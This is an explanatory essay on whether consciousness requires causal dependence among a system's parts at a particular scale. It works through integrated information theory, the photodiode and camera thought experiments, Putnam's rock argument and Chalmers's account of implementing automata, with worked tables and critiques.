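# Is causal dependence at the right scale what makes a system conscious?

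## What do states, causal dependence and scale mean here?

To be conscious is to have experiences. A person in dreamless sleep is not conscious, but becomes conscious when she wakes and sees a white wall. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition, which goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that a system is conscious if "there is something it is like to be" that system. This definition does not require intelligence, speech or self-knowledge. A dreamer, for example, is conscious even though she lies still and answers nobody.

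Nobody can observe another's experience directly, so researchers infer it from reports and behaviour. In *Consciousness and complexity*, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) reviewed 182 studies of brain activity and consciousness. They counted a person as conscious if she reported an experience at the time or afterwards (as people do after dreams or ketamine anaesthesia), or gave minimal but reliable behavioural signs. These criteria work fairly well for people but help much less with an ant colony or a computer. Judging those cases requires a theory of what it is about a brain that makes a person conscious.

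One influential family of theories explains consciousness by how the parts of a brain act on one another. The most detailed is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Much of the vocabulary below comes from IIT, but one can use it without accepting the theory.

### States and repertoires

A state is one complete way a system, or a part of it, can be at a moment. A unit is a part that a given description treats as indivisible. A light switch, taken as a unit, has two states. The repertoire of a system is the set of states it could be in. Each added switch doubles the number of states, so two switches have four, three have eight, and n two-state units have 2^n. Ten such units have 1,024 states, and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

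The formula needs only n. It gives the same answer for 300 switches lying loose in a box and for 300 switches in a circuit. (Wires can even shrink the number of states a system visits when nobody interferes with it, because they force some units to agree.)

A larger repertoire of states makes each state more informative, because it rules out more alternatives. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so a toss yields log2(2) = 1 bit of information; a roll of a fair die, with six, yields log2(6), or about 2.59 bits. Tononi's founding paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), applies this to a photodiode (a simple light sensor) and a person in front of the same screen. When the screen lights up, the diode enters one of two possible states, while the person enters one of an enormous number, since she could have seen any frame of any film instead.

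This comparison uses "repertoire" for both the physical states a brain could be in and the experiences a person could have. These are distinct, since two brain states that differ only in the position of one molecule might go with the same experience. Tononi (2005) wrote in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* that nobody had tried to estimate the size of the human repertoire of experiences, though he thought it was clearly vast.

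### Correlation, succession and causal dependence

Part B causally depends on part A if setting A to a different state would change the probabilities of B's later states. Setting A means intervening to put it into a chosen state, whatever it would otherwise have done, while leaving everything else as it was. People often mistake two weaker relations for causal dependence.

Correlation measures how often states occur together. Suppose a coin toss switches a unit C on or off at every step, and units A and B each copy C one step later, with a 10 per cent chance of error. A and B then agree 82 per cent of the time (both copy correctly in 81 per cent of steps, and both err in 1 per cent). Someone who watched only A and B might well conclude that one drives the other. But if an experimenter forces A on, the odds for B don't change, because B copies C, which statisticians call a common driver of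 A and B.

Succession is an even weaker relation. The frames of a film follow one another in a fixed order, but painting over one frame doesn't change the next.

Causal dependence can also exist where an observer finds no correlation. A sprinkler depends on heat even in a building that never burns, but fifty years of records from that building would show no relation between the two, because neither ever varied. So the definition concerns what would happen under interventions that may never take place. A record of what did happen can suggest dependence where there is none or fail to show dependence that exists.

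Sarasso and colleagues call controlled perturbation the ideal way to establish causes and effects in a brain, but in 159 of the studies they reviewed, researchers only observed, often with statistical corrections meant to reduce the influence of common causes. *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes the ideal procedure. An experimenter divides a system into parts A and B, replaces A's outputs with random noise so that every possible output occurs equally often, and measures how varied B's responses are. Because the noise comes from outside the system, B cannot be driving A and no third part can be driving both, so any statistical dependence between A's outputs and B's states must come from A's effect on B. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with noise in B's outputs, and the two results can differ.

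### Reading dependence off a table

A transition probability matrix is a table that gives, for each present state of a system, the probability of every next state. For example, a system might have two units, A and B, each off (0) or on (1). At every step, B copies A's present state, with a 10 per cent chance of error, and A goes on or off at random. The first digit in each pair below is A's state and the second is B's.

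| Present state (A, B) | Next: 0, 0 | Next: 0, 1 | Next: 1, 0 | Next: 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

We can test whether B depends on A by comparing the rows for 0, 0 and 1, 0, where B's present state is the same but A's differs. The probability that B is on at the next step is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 in the first row and 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 in the second, so B depends heavily on A.

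To test the reverse direction, we hold A fixed and change B by comparing the row for 0, 0 with the row for 0, 1. The rows are identical, so B's present state makes no difference to anything that happens next, and the influence in this system runs one way only. If A also copied B, again with a 10 per cent chance of error, each unit would depend on the other. The row for 0, 0 would then be 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01, and the row for 0, 1 would be 0.09, 0.01, 0.81, 0.09.

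The reading works only if the numbers in the table come from interventions. Albantakis and colleagues state that each row gives what happens after someone puts the system in that present state, including states it would never reach by itself. They also assume that the system moves in discrete steps and has finitely many states, and that the units' next states are independent of one another given the present state of the whole. This last assumption lets us calculate each entry above by multiplying a probability for A by a probability for B (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45).

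Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) write in *Glossary of IIT Terms* that researchers can get the numbers for a unit by feeding it every possible input and recording what it does, or by calculating its behaviour from a mathematical model. Neither method is practical for a whole brain, because the table for n units has 2^n rows and 2^n columns, which is more than a million entries for just ten units.

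The table covers dependence within the system. A brain also depends on things outside the units under study, such as its supply of oxygenated blood. In IIT, the analyst treats those as background conditions and holds them fixed in their current state.

### Scale

So far the units have come ready-made. In a real system somebody has to decide what the units are, and the decision has more than one part. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list three choices: how to divide the matter into components, how long a time step to use, and what counts as a state of a component. Together these choices fix a scale, or "grain" in IIT's vocabulary. Here is one neuron at three scales:

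| Description | Unit | States of the unit | Time step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecules | an ion channel, a protein pore in the cell's membrane | open or closed | microseconds |
| A spiking cell | the whole neuron | fires or does not fire | a few milliseconds |
| A member of a column | a minicolumn, a group of neighbouring neurons that share inputs and outputs | several levels of firing | a few hundred milliseconds |

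The neuron is a single unit only in the middle row. At the molecular scale it is many units, and at the scale of the column it is one contributor among many. If a neighbour fires in its place, the column's state doesn't change.

Coarse-graining means treating several fine states, parts or time steps as one coarser one. Suppose a column has 100 neurons, each firing or silent. If we track each neuron separately, the column has 2^100 states, about 1.3 × 10^30. If we count only how many neurons are firing, it has 101 states, and about 10^29 of the fine states become the single coarse state "fifty firing". The finer of two descriptions is called micro and the coarser macro. These terms are relative, so a neuron is macro relative to its molecules and micro relative to its column.

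Whether parts depend on one another can change with the scale, even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose two units, A and B, repeatedly swap states without error. If one time step covers one swap, each unit's next state depends entirely on the other unit. If it covers two swaps, each unit returns to its starting state, so its next state depends only on its own present state. If we instead merge the pair into a single unit whose state is how many of the two are on, there are no separate parts to depend on one another.

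Whether one part of a brain affects another also depends on the timescale. *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes a thought experiment in which one half of a brain is stimulated in many different ways and the other half is checked for effects. After a tenth of a millisecond there would be none, because no signal would have had time to arrive, but after about 100 milliseconds different stimuli would have produced different responses. Experience seems to have its own timescale too. Tononi cites evidence that a sensory experience takes at least 100 to 200 milliseconds to form, and that a single conscious moment lasts no longer than two or three seconds.

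A neuroscientist can choose whichever scale suits the problem at hand, but whether a patient is having an experience surely does not depend on how her doctor divides up her brain. Albantakis and colleagues therefore insist that the units, states and time steps of a conscious system must have one definite grain, which no observer gets to choose. Much of the disagreement among theorists is about what rule selects that grain.

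### Where the idea came from

In a 1998 paper in *Science*, Tononi and the biologist Gerald Edelman started from two features of experience. Each experience is integrated, in that a person sees one scene rather than separate left and right halves. Each is also differentiated, in that it is one of a huge number the person might have had. Tononi and Edelman inferred that the neural process behind experience must have both features. On their dynamic core hypothesis, as Sarasso and colleagues recount it, a group of neurons contributes directly to experience only if it belongs to a widespread cluster that becomes integrated within hundreds of milliseconds and can produce many different activity patterns.

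According to *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, neural complexity is low when the components of a nervous system are either completely independent or completely interdependent, and high when they combine some independence with some dependence. Neurons that all fire at the same time, as in some seizures, are well integrated but can produce few patterns of activity.

Neural complexity, however, is based on statistical dependence, or correlation. Tononi's 2004 theory, IIT, instead used the noise-injection procedure, which measures causal dependence. Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT also proposed a necessary and sufficient basis for consciousness, whereas the dynamic core hypothesis had not specified a sufficient one. In the 2004 paper, Tononi also argued that integration reaches a maximum at a particular grain of space and time, and that one should look for the conscious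 system at that grain.

### Three claims

The question whether consciousness needs causal dependence at the right scale breaks into three claims:

1. Having many possible states is not sufficient for consciousness (the insufficiency claim).
2. A conscious system must have parts that causally depend on one another (the dependence claim).
3. That dependence must hold at a particular scale (the scale claim).

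Each claim is stronger than the one before, and a person can accept an earlier claim without accepting the later ones. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious will accept the insufficiency claim for reasons unrelated to dependence. Someone who thinks that consciousness consists in passing through the right sequence of states, however the sequence comes about, will also accept the insufficiency claim but reject the dependence claim. A person can also hold that the parts must affect one another while denying that any scale is privileged. But anyone who accepts the dependence claim must also accept the insufficiency claim, because unconnected switches in a box can have as many states as one likes.

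The scale claim probably needs the most defence. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) note a widespread assumption that the micro level is causally complete, which would leave nothing for larger scales to cause, and argue that it is wrong. If the assumption is right, a scale claim that favours neurons or columns over their molecules looks hard to defend, at least if causal power determines the right scale.

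All three claims state conditions that a conscious system must meet, but none says that causal dependence is enough for consciousness. The air masses in a storm, for example, also affect one another. IIT makes a stronger claim. Its proponents hold that its full list of physical conditions is sufficient as well as necessary, and that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* notes that this identity is a separate step in the argument, because one could accept the physical conditions as necessary, or even as sufficient, without accepting the identity.

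## Why is a large number of states not enough?

The best-known argument against counting states comes from two thought experiments that Tononi set out in *An information integration theory of consciousness* and has retold several times since. He tells them as stories, but numbered steps make it easier to see where someone might object.

The photodiode comparison, which served earlier to illustrate repertoires, becomes this argument:

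1. A person and a photodiode face a screen that goes on and off, and both signal correctly whether it is light or dark.
2. The person sees light, but the photodiode presumably sees nothing.
3. So being able to tell light from dark is not enough for seeing light.
4. The photodiode has two states, and the person has an enormous number.
5. This difference in repertoire explains the difference in experience.
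6. So a conscious system needs a large repertoire.

The camera experiment then supplies a large repertoire without a person:

1. An idealised one-megapixel sensor is a chip of a million photodiodes with two states each. It has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits, and enters a different one for every frame of every film.
2. The sensor is not conscious.
3. So a large repertoire is not enough for consciousness.
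4. No photodiode on the chip affects any other. If someone cut the chip into a million separate photodiodes, the camera would take the same pictures.
5. The parts of the brain that support consciousness do affect one another, and disconnecting them destroys or divides experience.
6. This difference explains why the person is conscious and the sensor is not. So a conscious system must have parts that causally depend on one another.

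The insufficiency claim arrives at step 3 of the camera argument and needs only the two steps before it. The dependence claim arrives at step 6 and needs a good deal more. Neither relies on the photodiode experiment, so someone who thinks that a system with only a few states could be conscious can still accept both. (The word "idealised" matters, because the photodiodes in a real camera share a power supply and the circuits that read them out.)

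Tononi (2012), in *What Is the Fundamental Nature of Consciousness?*, has a fictional Galileo cut a camera's sensor in two and photograph the Italian word SONO, "I am". The picture still comes out whole. Galileo then recalls a man whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected. One hemisphere would see SO ("I know") and the other NO ("no"), and nobody would see SONO. The comparison is a little uneven, since Galileo judges the camera by its pictures and the man by what he experiences. If a sensor did feel something, we couldn't tell from its pictures whether the cut had changed the feeling.

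### Equal numbers of states, different dependence

Two pairs of switches show the difference between having many states and having parts that depend on one another. In the self-copying pair, each switch copies its own previous state, while in the swapping pair, each copies the other's. All the switches copy without error.

| Present state | Next state, self-copying pair | Next state, swapping pair |
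| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an experimenter starts each pair equally often in each of its four states, and an onlooker has to work out the starting state from the state one step later. Before she looks, the four options are equally likely, so her uncertainty is log2(4) = 2 bits. If she then sees 1, 0, the self-copying pair must have started in 1, 0 and the swapping pair in 0, 1. Only one option is left in both cases, so each pair's present state carries 2 bits about its past.

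Now she looks at one switch at a time and treats its input from the other switch as noise, equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- **Self-copying pair.** The left switch is on, so it was on before, which is 1 bit. The right switch is off, so it was off before, which is another bit. Taken separately, the switches already point to 1, 0 as the starting state. The whole adds 2 − 2 = 0 bits.
- **Swapping pair.** The left switch is on, but it got that state from the right switch, so its own last state could have been either. That is 0 bits, and the same goes for the right switch. Taken separately, the switches leave all four starting states equally likely. The whole adds 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

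*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) analyses the swapping pair, which it calls a couple. Its general formula compares two probability distributions over past states, one from the whole system and one from its parts taken separately. For the swapping pair, the true starting state has a probability of 1 in the first distribution and 1/4 in the second, so the formula gives log2(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2. For the self-copying pair, the probability is 1 in both, so the formula gives log2(1) = 0.

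It isn't enough for some parts to depend on some others. Balduzzi and Tononi put two couples side by side, with no connection between them. This system has 16 states and carries 4 bits about its past. If we divide it by cutting through both couples, the whole seems to add 4 bits. But if we divide it between the couples, each accounts for 2 bits by itself and the whole adds nothing. The analyst therefore has to search for the division at which the whole adds least, because that is where a collection of separate systems would show itself. (Later versions of IIT build on the same idea with a different measure, φs.)

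A system can have many possible states without its current state carrying any information about its previous one. A system of n two-state units can generate at most n bits by this measure, and it may generate none. For example, three units that turn on and off at random have eight possible states, but whatever state they are in now, they could have been in any of the eight before.

The camera's million bits are about the scene in front of the lens, while the 2 bits in the example are about the pair's own past. A photodiode that only responds to incoming light retains nothing of its own past. Balduzzi and Tononi treat such outside input as noise, so by their measure an ideal sensor generates 0 bits, even before integration is considered. The self-copying pair is more like a memory chip that holds a picture. The chip carries a million bits from one moment to the next, but each cell carries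 only its own bit.

The answer also depends on what we count as a part. Balduzzi and Tononi describe two components with 2^n states each, where the lower component copies the upper. The whole appears to add n bits, and we could make n as large as we liked. But suppose each component is a bank of n switches, and each switch in the lower bank copies the one above it. Two camera sensors wired together pixel by pixel would be an example. At that finer scale, the system is n separate pairs that don't influence each other, so the whole adds 0 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi concluded that the analysis must start from elementary components, but later versions of IIT did not keep this rule.

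### Would correlated pixels be enough?

The pixels in a real photograph are correlated. If one shows white wall, its neighbour probably does too. Suppose two pixels face a wall under a flickering lamp, so that both are on half the time and both are off half the time. Each pixel alone has 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does the pair, because we can work out the state of one pixel from the other. The pixels therefore share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Someone who measured integration by correlation would call the pair partly integrated.

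But the lamp is a common driver of the two pixels, like the coin in the earlier example. If we shine a pinpoint of light on one pixel while the lamp is off, the other stays dark.

Balduzzi and Tononi consider a harder case, in which the copying is causal. Three logic gates act on one another and, in a certain state, generate 3 bits of integrated information. Three further units each copy one of the gates, so changing a gate would change its copy. But the six units together generate no integrated information, because the copies provide no information about the past that the gates don't already provide. By this measure, a scanner that recorded the state of every neuron in a person's brain would not become part of the conscious system.

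### How much rests on intuition?

Step 2 of the camera argument, that the sensor isn't conscious, is an intuition. In 2004 Tononi wrote that nobody would believe the camera was conscious, while Balduzzi and Tononi wrote more cautiously that few would argue it was. Someone who thinks all matter has some faint experience may well disagree.

Tononi himself came to disagree about the photodiode. A character in the 2012 chapter says that each photodiode has "a wisp of consciousness", worth one bit, while the sensor as a whole has none. This is compatible with the camera argument, because the argument's conclusion is about the whole sensor. A million faint experiences of single dots would not add up to an experience of the picture. Tononi uses an example from the psychologist William James, who imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word,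 nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

The photodiode argument has a bigger problem, because its second step is that the photodiode presumably sees nothing. If the photodiode does see something, the argument can show at most that a larger repertoire brings more consciousness.

The word "photodiode" has also changed meaning in this literature. The "minimally conscious photodiode" in Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, needs a feedback loop between two elements. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023) describes the photodiode as two gates that copy each other, which is the swapping pair. An ordinary light sensor has no such loop, so on the later theory a camera chip need not contain a million minimally conscious parts.

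In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) rejects the photodiode argument at step 5. He accepts that mammalian brains distinguish a huge number of states, but he thinks this follows trivially from their function of representing information. He doesn't share the intuition that ruling out alternatives produces experience, and he finds no argument for it beyond the thought experiment.

The philosopher Tim Bayne (2018) makes a related point in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, where he notes that people with achromatopsia have lost the ability to see colours but still see light and motion. So a person can see a lit screen as light without being able to see a red one. *An information integration theory of consciousness* offers a possible reply. If we removed from a brain, one after another, the elements that contribute to other colours, shapes,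 sounds and thoughts, the experience of blue would become less and less specific until "seeing blue" meant nothing. On this view, achromatopsia is a small step in a gradual loss. But this doesn't answer Bayne's complaint that nobody has said how wide a range of possible experiences a person needs in order to have any one of them.

A better objection, which doesn't depend on how we feel about cameras, is that if a large number of states were enough, it wouldn't matter where the parts were. Half the photodiodes in a camera in Oslo and half of those in a camera in Lima also make a set of a million, with 2^1,000,000 states, so that set would be conscious too. So would any other large selection of photodiodes, and a single chip contains 2^1,000,000 different selections. Tononi makes a similar point with two astronomers who watch opposite halves of the sky at the same moment. Nobody sees the whole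 sky, and moving them closer together wouldn't help unless they could interact.

A determined opponent could accept all these subjects, but they are much harder to accept than one conscious camera. Requiring causal dependence reduces the number of subjects but still leaves many. In the same chapter, a sceptical character points out that a brain, the same brain minus one neuron, the whole body and two people in conversation are all made of interacting parts. If interaction were enough, each would be a separate subject, nested one inside another. Tononi responds by adding a rule that only the set with the most integrated information is conscious. The camera experiment alone does not support that rule.

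A later dispute, described by Cerullo, also suggests that the intuition about cameras is weak evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT implies that simple grids of logic gates have a great deal of consciousness. Tononi replied that common sense could not be used against the theory. If intuitions about logic gates count for so little, an intuition about photodiodes can't count for much more. The camera may still be a good way to explain the dependence claim, but the claim needs other support.

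### What exactly is the camera missing?

Even if the sensor feels nothing, the lack of influence between its parts is only one of many ways it differs from a person. It also isn't alive, has no goals, and has no loops in its wiring. Step 6 of the camera argument attributes the sensor's lack of feeling entirely to the first difference.

Cerullo invents a rival to integrated information theory (IIT), which he calls Circular Coordinated Message Theory and describes as trivial. It holds that consciousness is information travelling in feedback loops, and its quantity, Omicron, measures how much more information circulates in the whole than in its parts. A photodiode has no loops and a brain has many, so the theory distinguishes them just as well as IIT does. It also predicts two conscious systems after a split-brain operation, since each hemisphere keeps its own loops. Like IIT, it implies that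 the cerebellum contributes no consciousness. Cerullo concludes that these cases don't favour IIT.

This seems right as an objection to IIT's particular quantity, but it weakens the dependence claim much less. Cerullo's rival theory also requires causal dependence, because a message can only travel round a loop if each part of the loop affects the next. A theory that competed with the dependence claim would have to explain why the camera isn't conscious by its lack of something that parts could have without affecting one another, such as being alive or passing through the right sequence of states (an idea that the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about a rock challenges).

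### From a unified experience to an integrated brain

IIT's own reason for choosing dependence is the unity of experience. The theory starts from axioms, which are meant to be self-evident truths about every experience. The integration axiom in *System Integrated Information* (2023) states that experience is "a whole, irreducible to separate experiences". The corresponding postulate is that the physical system's causal powers must not reduce to those of separate parts. This reasoning holds only if every experience is unified and unity in an experience requires integration in its physical basis.

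Bayne holds that an axiom must be self-evidently true of every possible conscious being and must rule something out. He considers three readings of the integration axiom and argues that none meets both requirements.

| What "experience is unified" might mean | Bayne's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Any two experiences a person has at once combine into a content that is more than the two side by side, as SO and NO combine into SONO. | Someone can hear birdsong and feel a dull pain in the calves without the two combining. In associative agnosia, patients see the features and parts of an object but cannot put them together. |
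| Each element of an experience requires all the others, so the pain could not exist without the birdsong. | Two people could then share no experience unless they shared every experience. Researchers who study how people see shapes assume the opposite. |
| No experience is built up out of simpler experiences. | Introspection cannot settle this, because nobody has first-person access to the causal structure beneath experience. Even if it is true of humans, it may not be true of every mind. |

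Defenders of IIT can reply that the axiom means something weaker than any of these. *IIT 4.0* presents the axioms as true of every conceivable experience, and *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) explains that an experience can feel fragmented, or contain two unrelated things such as the sight of a chair and the sound of music, and still be one experience. The birdsong and the pain don't have to combine into anything, as long as one person has them together as part of a single overall experience. This answers the birdsong case and is much closer to what most people would recognise in themselves.

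Bayne is willing to take this weaker thesis seriously for human beings. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, he doubts that introspection could tell us whether it also holds for cephalopods such as octopuses, since human minds might be unusual. In the same symposium, the philosopher Colin Klein objects that the photodiode, which IIT counts as minimally conscious, seems to have no components to integrate. If so, the simplest system that IIT counts as conscious would violate the theory's own axiom.

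The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defends the axioms of integrated information theory by arguing that brain evidence alone is not enough. Researchers can check a theory of consciousness only against people and fairly similar animals, whose reports and behaviour give some guidance. To apply the theory to unresponsive patients or very different creatures, they need a principle that these checks cannot establish alone, and reflection on one's own experience is the most plausible source. On her view, the axioms and the brain evidence support each other. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2015), also left open whether the axioms are valid, complete and independent. The unity of all experience is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though hardly self-evident.

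The step to the physical basis is the weaker of the two. Cerullo objects that IIT's integration axiom confuses integration with the unity of experience that philosophers describe, and these are certainly different properties. A thing's basis need not share its features. For example, a printed story can be unified even though no letter on the page affects any other. So a person might accept that experience is always unified and still ask why its basis must consist of interacting parts.

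Bayne notes that IIT's proponents usually write as if the postulates followed deductively from the axioms, as theorems follow from Euclid's axioms. He finds it far more plausible to treat the step as an inference to the best explanation, like inferring from wet streets that it rained last night. Mørch accepts that the step may rely on additional, uncertain premises. But an inference to the best explanation requires showing that the explanation is better than its rivals, and in 2018 Bayne found no attempt in the IIT literature to consider any rivals.

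The missing premise is probably roughly that nothing makes two sets of parts the basis of one experience rather than two if neither set affects the other. The cameras in Oslo and Lima give it some support, because without influence between the parts, any reason for grouping one million photodiodes together seems to be an equally good reason for grouping a different million. The printed story doesn't refute the premise, because the story gets its unity from a reader, and an experience has no outside reader. Some people could still reject the premise by holding that a soul unifies experience, or that belonging to one living body does. They would have to explain why cutting the connections between two hemispheres should divide experience at all, since it leaves the body in one piece. Bayne himself counts it in IIT's favour that it offers a natural explanation of why human experience is typically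 unified, which many theories don't.

If the inference succeeds, it gives only a necessary condition, which is that a system has no experience as a whole if it divides into parts that don't influence one another, however many states it has. The swapping pair meets this condition as fully as two switches can, but neither thought experiment gives a reason to think that two switches feel anything. Cerullo similarly argues that even if the photodiode argument were sound, it would show at most that consciousness requires integrated information, IIT's central quantity.

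## Would the right states be enough if the parts did not cause them?

The reason a camera sensor isn't conscious may be that it goes through the wrong states, rather than that its parts are unconnected. On this view, an experience consists of going through a certain sequence of states, and anything that goes through a matching sequence has the same experience, even if its parts never affect one another. The view is attractive because it ties experience to what actually happens in a brain, where at any moment some neurons fire and others don't. Its main difficulty is that matching sequences may be extremely common.

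### Putnam's rock

Computational functionalism is the view that a system has a mind if it runs the right computation, whatever it is made of. Putnam, who had earlier defended this view, argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object runs every computation of a certain simple kind. If one of those computations were enough for a mind, a rock would have a mind.

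The computations in question are finite-state automata. An automaton has a list of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which, so it amounts to a transition table in which every probability is 0 or 1. The proof concerns automata that take no input from outside. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because light and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it a little.
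2. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Call the set of total states it passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. No total state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6".
5. The rock has now gone through ABABABA, so it has run the automaton.

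The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. So if going through seven steps of one such automaton were enough for a toothache, the rock would have had a toothache by 12:07.

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only a record of one run, whereas an automaton's rule also covers runs that never happen. If a gust of wind had hit at 12:03, the rock might have entered a total state outside all seven sets, so even the steps it did take were not reliable. And if the automaton also has a state C that leads to D, the proof doesn't establish which state of the rock counts as C, let alone that it would lead to D. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did, but it wouldn't be a cognitive system. Many people's first objection is that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a real state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he sees no objective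 line between natural and unnatural states that would rule it out.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then repairs the proof himself. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through one new state after another, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose also that the automaton has four states, with A leading to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. We can label the combined states of the clock and dial like this:

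| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

In the actual run, the dial is set to 1 and the object goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the object would have gone through C, D, A, B, as the rule requires. So the object meets the conditions about what would have happened as well as the conditions about what did happen. A bigger automaton may need more dial positions, and the clock must always move to a new state, but Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain something suitable. For example, the possible marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

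For automata of this kind, having enough states is sufficient. The clock and the dial don't affect each other, so no causal dependence between the parts is needed either. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each is just one or more chains of states that end in loops.

An automaton with inputs is more complicated, because the same state can lead to different states depending on the input. Putnam admitted that a rock doesn't implement every such automaton, since it would need the right outputs. But he argued that anything with the right outputs for each input would implement every automaton with the same behaviour.

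Chalmers shows that this is almost true. The object needs only a dial and a complete record of its inputs. Each possible history of inputs leaves the record in a different state, and we can label that state with the state the automaton would have reached after the same history. With two possible inputs at each step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps, so the record needs many states, but the object doesn't need to compute anything from them.

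Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. By this method, the first device implements the second's calculation once it has a dial and a recorder. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it. If minds were automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

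### When numbers stop being enough

These tricks work because they treat the state of the whole system as undivided. Chalmers therefore turns to what he calls combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of substates, one for each component. Each component's next substate can depend on the present substates of the others. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must change as the automaton's rules specify from every combination of substates.

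In the swapping pair, each of two switches copies the other, so a pair that starts at 0, 1 goes to 1, 0. Suppose we look for this pair in a rock whose left and right halves don't affect each other. The left half goes from state a1 to a2 while the right half goes from b1 to b2. We label a1 as 0 and b1 as 1, then label a2 as 1 and b2 as 0 so that the rock's actual run matches the pair's.

But suppose the left half had been in a1 while the right half was in b2. We labelled that combination 0, 0, and the swapping pair would stay at 0, 0. The left half would still go to a2, which we labelled 1. Neither different labels nor more states would help, because the left half's next state would have to depend on the state of the right half, and it can't.

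This supports the dependence claim better than the camera example does, because it doesn't rely on anyone's intuition about what a camera feels. It does rely on the assumption that a mind is a computation with many components. Anyone who accepts this, and also that the computation's rule covers runs that never happen, must conclude that a mind needs parts that affect one another.

The definition has some loopholes. Chalmers himself describes a system with three components, each of which stores a complete record of all three at every step. Such a system would pass his test for almost any automaton. It could not exist in practice, because the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length after 100 steps. Chalmers still counts it as a problem, since the system seems to lack the right causal structure even though its parts constantly affect one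 another. Brown, of Trinity University, suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs also have trivial implementations, much like those that such automata were meant to exclude. This matters because Chalmers uses an automaton without inputs as one way to describe a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed but still thinking.

Another question is what counts as a component. Chalmers shows that if components may overlap, any system that implements the undivided version of an automaton also implements the version with parts, so the extra structure adds no constraint. But requiring each component to occupy a fixed region seems too strict, because ordinary computers with virtual memory move their data from place to place.

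Finally, one object can implement many computations at once. Chalmers expects a brain to implement different automata depending on which part we look at and in how much detail, and he says our choice of description may depend on our purposes. Shagrir argues that existing accounts of implementation allow a single system to run several complex automata simultaneously, so the system might have several minds if computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts this for a computer that runs two suitable programs. It is harder to accept for a person whose neurons and molecules run different automata, which is one reason theorists who accept the dependence claim also ask about scale.

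### Which states belong to the system itself?

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Ma and Kanai proposed two conditions that a computation must meet to be a candidate for the basis of consciousness. First, whether a system performs the computation must not depend on how anyone labels the system's states, just as the angles of a triangle don't depend on which axis we call x. Second, the system's variables must constrain one another in a way that interventions would reveal.

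Ma and Kanai test the second condition on several devices. A lookup table, which stores an answer for every input, can behave exactly like a brain, but it has no set of variables that constrain one another as a brain's do. A recording of a brain's activity fails because changing one of its intermediate states doesn't have the effects it would have in the brain. A two-metal strip that bends as it warms responds reliably to interventions, but it has only one relevant variable and no others for it to constrain. A small network of units that settle into stored patterns passes. Ma and Kanai don't think this network is conscious, since they offer necessary conditions rather than sufficient ones.

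Their companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), deals more directly with Putnam's labels. It distinguishes implementing a computation from intrinsically realising it. A system intrinsically realises a computation only if each group of physical states that we treat as one computational state is a real distinction in the system, one that affects how the system behaves and how it responds when disturbed. In a transistor circuit, for example, whether a high voltage opens the next gate doesn't depend on whether we call that voltage "1" or "0". In the table above, the label A covers three combinations of clock and dial, but no part of the object responds to those three in the same way, so the grouping exists only in our labels. Chalmers's system of ever-longer records would probably fail for the same reason.

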